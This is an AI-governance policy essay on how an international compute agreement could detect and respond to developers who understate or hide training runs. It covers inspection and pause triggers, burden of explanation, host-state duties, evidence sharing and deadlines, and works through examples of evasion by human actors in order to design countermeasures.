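In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) compare 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties and argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose a network that monitors power grids, chip exports and cloud use. An anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. They leave calibrating these triggers to later work.

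The trigger for a pause should be higher than that for an inspection. Suppose inspectors can use power records to estimate a run's compute with a standard error of 10%, and developers file 200 honest declarations a year. If the errors are normally distributed, about 4.5 of these declarations will appear to be understated by 20% or more each year, but only one every three or four years will appear to be understated by 30% or more.

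Pausing 100,000 chips for five days costs about $24 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If every developer had that many chips, pausing at a 20% gap would cost honest developers about $109 million a year, while pausing at a 30% gap would cost them about $6 million. A 20% gap should therefore lead to more inspections, and a 30% gap should lead to a pause.

Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools used for both verification and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In a two-country agreement, that would restore each country's veto. A pause that starts automatically and expires after a few days would limit the damage without needing approval. Similarly, Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the technical body change a compute threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.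 Only the inspectors' own measurements should trigger a pause, because a government could invent a tip to stop a rival's work.

Someone also has to be able to carry out the pause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering and hardware enforcement among the mechanisms not yet good enough for governance. For now, the operator would have to switch off the power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can do this for a whole monitored facility from a single point, but this would also stop the work of every other customer there.

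### Making the declaring party explain

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify, so the owner, rather than its rivals, would bear the consequences of doubt. The draft allows five days for clarification, half the ten days allowed under the chemical weapons treaty, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

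A milder presumption would be enough for compute declarations. If a developer could not explain a discrepancy by the deadline, the official register would show the measured figure instead of the declared one. The other government would then have the accurate warning the agreement promised, and nobody would have to decide whether the developer had lied.

A duty to explain suits questions about a specific run, because the developer should have records of it, but not a general suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Finding one hidden cluster would disprove a government's statement that it has none, but no number of clean inspections can prove the statement. The duty to explain should therefore begin only with a measured discrepancy. This limit would also make it harder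 for a rival to collect secrets by asking questions.

Honest developers could fail to explain a discrepancy if they had deleted their records. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might protect customers' privacy by storing usage data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong. The first automatic step should therefore be an order to preserve records, which places little burden on developers if the alarm is false.

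### Making host governments answer

Scher and colleagues would require every government to prevent forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction. They apply the same principle to research that crosses borders. If a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each government must stop the part that happens on its territory.

Governments may not know enough to choose responses before a culprit is named. Lee and Hedlin (2026) report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have more power over companies but divide supervision among several agencies. Asia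 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of the risks of the most advanced models, and that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating them either.

The proposals contain little on how a host government would learn who was renting its chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten review, six include challenge inspections but only two would make compute providers check their customers' identities.

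A rule that punished the host for every violation would therefore punish weak administration, and a rival could exploit it by renting chips in the host's territory. It would be better to require the host to stop the run, preserve the records and hand them over, and to punish it only if it failed. Scher and colleagues include part of this. A government that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and work can resume only with the technical body's approval. If the treaty also exempted a government that did this promptly from any penalty, a rival would gain little by framing it.

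### Who sees the evidence

Sending the evidence to every government lets each reach its own conclusion even if the accused blocks an official one. There is precedent for extensive sharing. Scher and colleagues note that the START I nuclear treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal communications and work logs. Each government would then learn what happened from its own inspectors.

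Daley favours much narrower sharing, with a monitoring system that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so if inspectors released everything after each alarm, a false alarm could do lasting harm.

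The parties could combine the two approaches by filtering routine reports and releasing fuller records only after a discrepancy, and only for the site and dates concerned. Scher and colleagues would give the unfiltered material only to the United States and China. Other members would have to rely on those two governments, which might be unwilling to publish evidence against themselves. Experts from other countries could examine the records on site without copying them.

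### A deadline and what happens when it passes

Scher and colleagues' draft sets deadlines for the accused government but none for the Council. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

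In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so catching up takes less time the later the follower starts. It takes 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. For the pause to hold, the leader needs at least 6.9 months in which a finding would still be useful. If it has less time, deterring the follower requires more monitoring than the two countries would be willing to pay for. Subtracting 6.9 months from the catch-up time gives the longest that the leader can take to decide and restart:

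| When the follower resumes work | Time to catch up | Time left to decide and restart |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 5.1 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.7 months |
| After 19 months | 6.9 months | None |

These figures rest on assumed payoffs, and Gan states that there is no evidence to guide some of them. The model also concerns a pause, whereas the reference case lets both countries continue. Deadlines should still need to shorten wherever computing power is growing, because one that is short enough when governments sign the agreement may be too long two years later. A treaty could therefore shorten its deadlines on a fixed schedule. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and ordered the referral to the Security Council in September 2026. A 15-month delay like this would be too long at any point in Gan's example.

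A deadline also needs a default outcome. Without one, the accused government only has to stall, but a heavy penalty would give the accuser a reason to stall instead. A suitable default would let the accuser withhold its own declarations until it received an explanation, because that needs no vote and is easy to reverse. Similarly, in Gan's model the wronged country resumes its own work without deciding which company or official on the other side was responsible.

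Some proposals have a far harsher default. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing them. The threat is powerful, but an honest country could lose its best chips because of a false alarm, and a government might seize the other country's chips for unrelated reasons.

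### Charging for repeated ambiguity

A violator may split a large violation into parts that are each too unclear to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging this by imposing part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. A simple version would charge developers the rental price of any chip-hours they could not explain.

In the hypothetical data centre with 194 million chip-hours a quarter, the typical error in the balance was 4.9 million chip-hours. An honest operator that paid whenever the balance came up short would pay for about 2 million chip-hours a quarter on average, or $3.9 million. That is 1% of the site's rental value, about the extra cost that Shavit expected developers to accept readily. Settling once a year would halve the charge, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

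This charge would only double the cost of the chips for a hidden run, and a company that expected a large advantage would pay it. The rate should therefore rise each year that a large gap remains unexplained, and payment should never end an investigation.

### An understated run, from start to finish

Suppose an American developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s but plans one of 3 × 10²⁶. At the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the declared run would take 67 days and the planned one 100. The table shows how the rules above apply to this case.

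| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 67 | The declared run should finish, but the chips continue at full power |
| 80 | Measured compute is 20% above the declared total. Inspectors order the developer to preserve its records, examine more chips and ask for an explanation |
| 85 | The developer blames a power meter. Inspectors test the meter and compare its readings with traces of the run stored on the chips |
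| 87 | The gap reaches 30% and both methods agree. The cluster stops for five days, and both governments receive the records from day 67 onwards |
| 92 | The pause ends. The register shows the measured figure, and the developer owes about $98 million for 49 million unexplained chip-hours |
| 122 | The governments' 30-day deadline passes. If Washington has neither obtained an explanation nor penalised the developer, Beijing may withhold its own declarations |

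The pause begins 13 days before the run would have finished. Nobody has to establish whether an employee, an executive or a ministry chose the false figure. The developer can end the dispute at any point by filing a corrected declaration, which would give China the warning it was entitled to. The host state's responsibility matters only if American officials protect the developer, for example by refusing to let inspectors cut the power.

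If the day-80 alarm were false, a few days of extra inspections would usually show that. An honest developer would lose the $24 million for a pause only if two independent methods made the same mistake. However, a developer could still cheat by using 15% more compute than it declared, which would keep it below the 20% trigger on most runs. The yearly charge would eventually expose a developer that did this on every run, but not one that did it once.

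### An undeclared run on rented chips

Suppose a customer splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among five providers in three countries, using five company names and renting 7,400 H100s from each provider for 90 days. There is no declaration to compare with the measurements, and each provider's chip-hour balance adds up because the provider truthfully lists the hours as rented. Neither comparison would trigger an automatic response, and inspectors would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

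A register of customer totals could trigger a suspension. If it linked the five names to one owner, it would show the customer reaching half the threshold on day 45. The providers would then suspend the accounts until the customer declared what it was doing. Inspectors would not need to know who the customer was. An honest customer would come forward to get its 37,000 chips back, after losing about $1.8 million for each day of the suspension. A violator would have to identify itself or give up the run. If the register did not link the names, the run would finish.

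When a whistleblower reveals the run months later, a pause is useless and the duties of the host governments matter most. All three would have to produce contracts, payment records and account logs by a deadline. If a government failed to, inspectors could record a breach without knowing who had trained the model. The United States and China would both receive the records and could compare them with their own intelligence about who had paid.

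The default that suited the understated run would be wrong here, because if Beijing stopped declaring its runs, it might punish Washington for something done by a third party or even by a Chinese company. The agreement could instead lower the threshold above which providers must report rented compute, for every customer and for a fixed period. The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft to change thresholds for 30 days could serve as a model. This would burden honest customers and do little to deter the violator, but it would make the same method harder to use again.

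Scher and colleagues would rely on prevention in this case. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP at the site, so the customer would need to divide its work into at least 10,000 pieces to avoid needing approval. This would require continuous inspection of almost every AI data centre, far more access than the reference case provides.

With less access, the agreement could make providers pay the charge for any large run that no customer admitted to. For 80 million chip-hours, the five providers would share a charge of $160 million. An honest provider could lose money because a customer deceived it, so providers would probably demand deposits and proof of ownership from anyone who wanted thousands of chips. Those checks would give investigators a name to start with in later cases.
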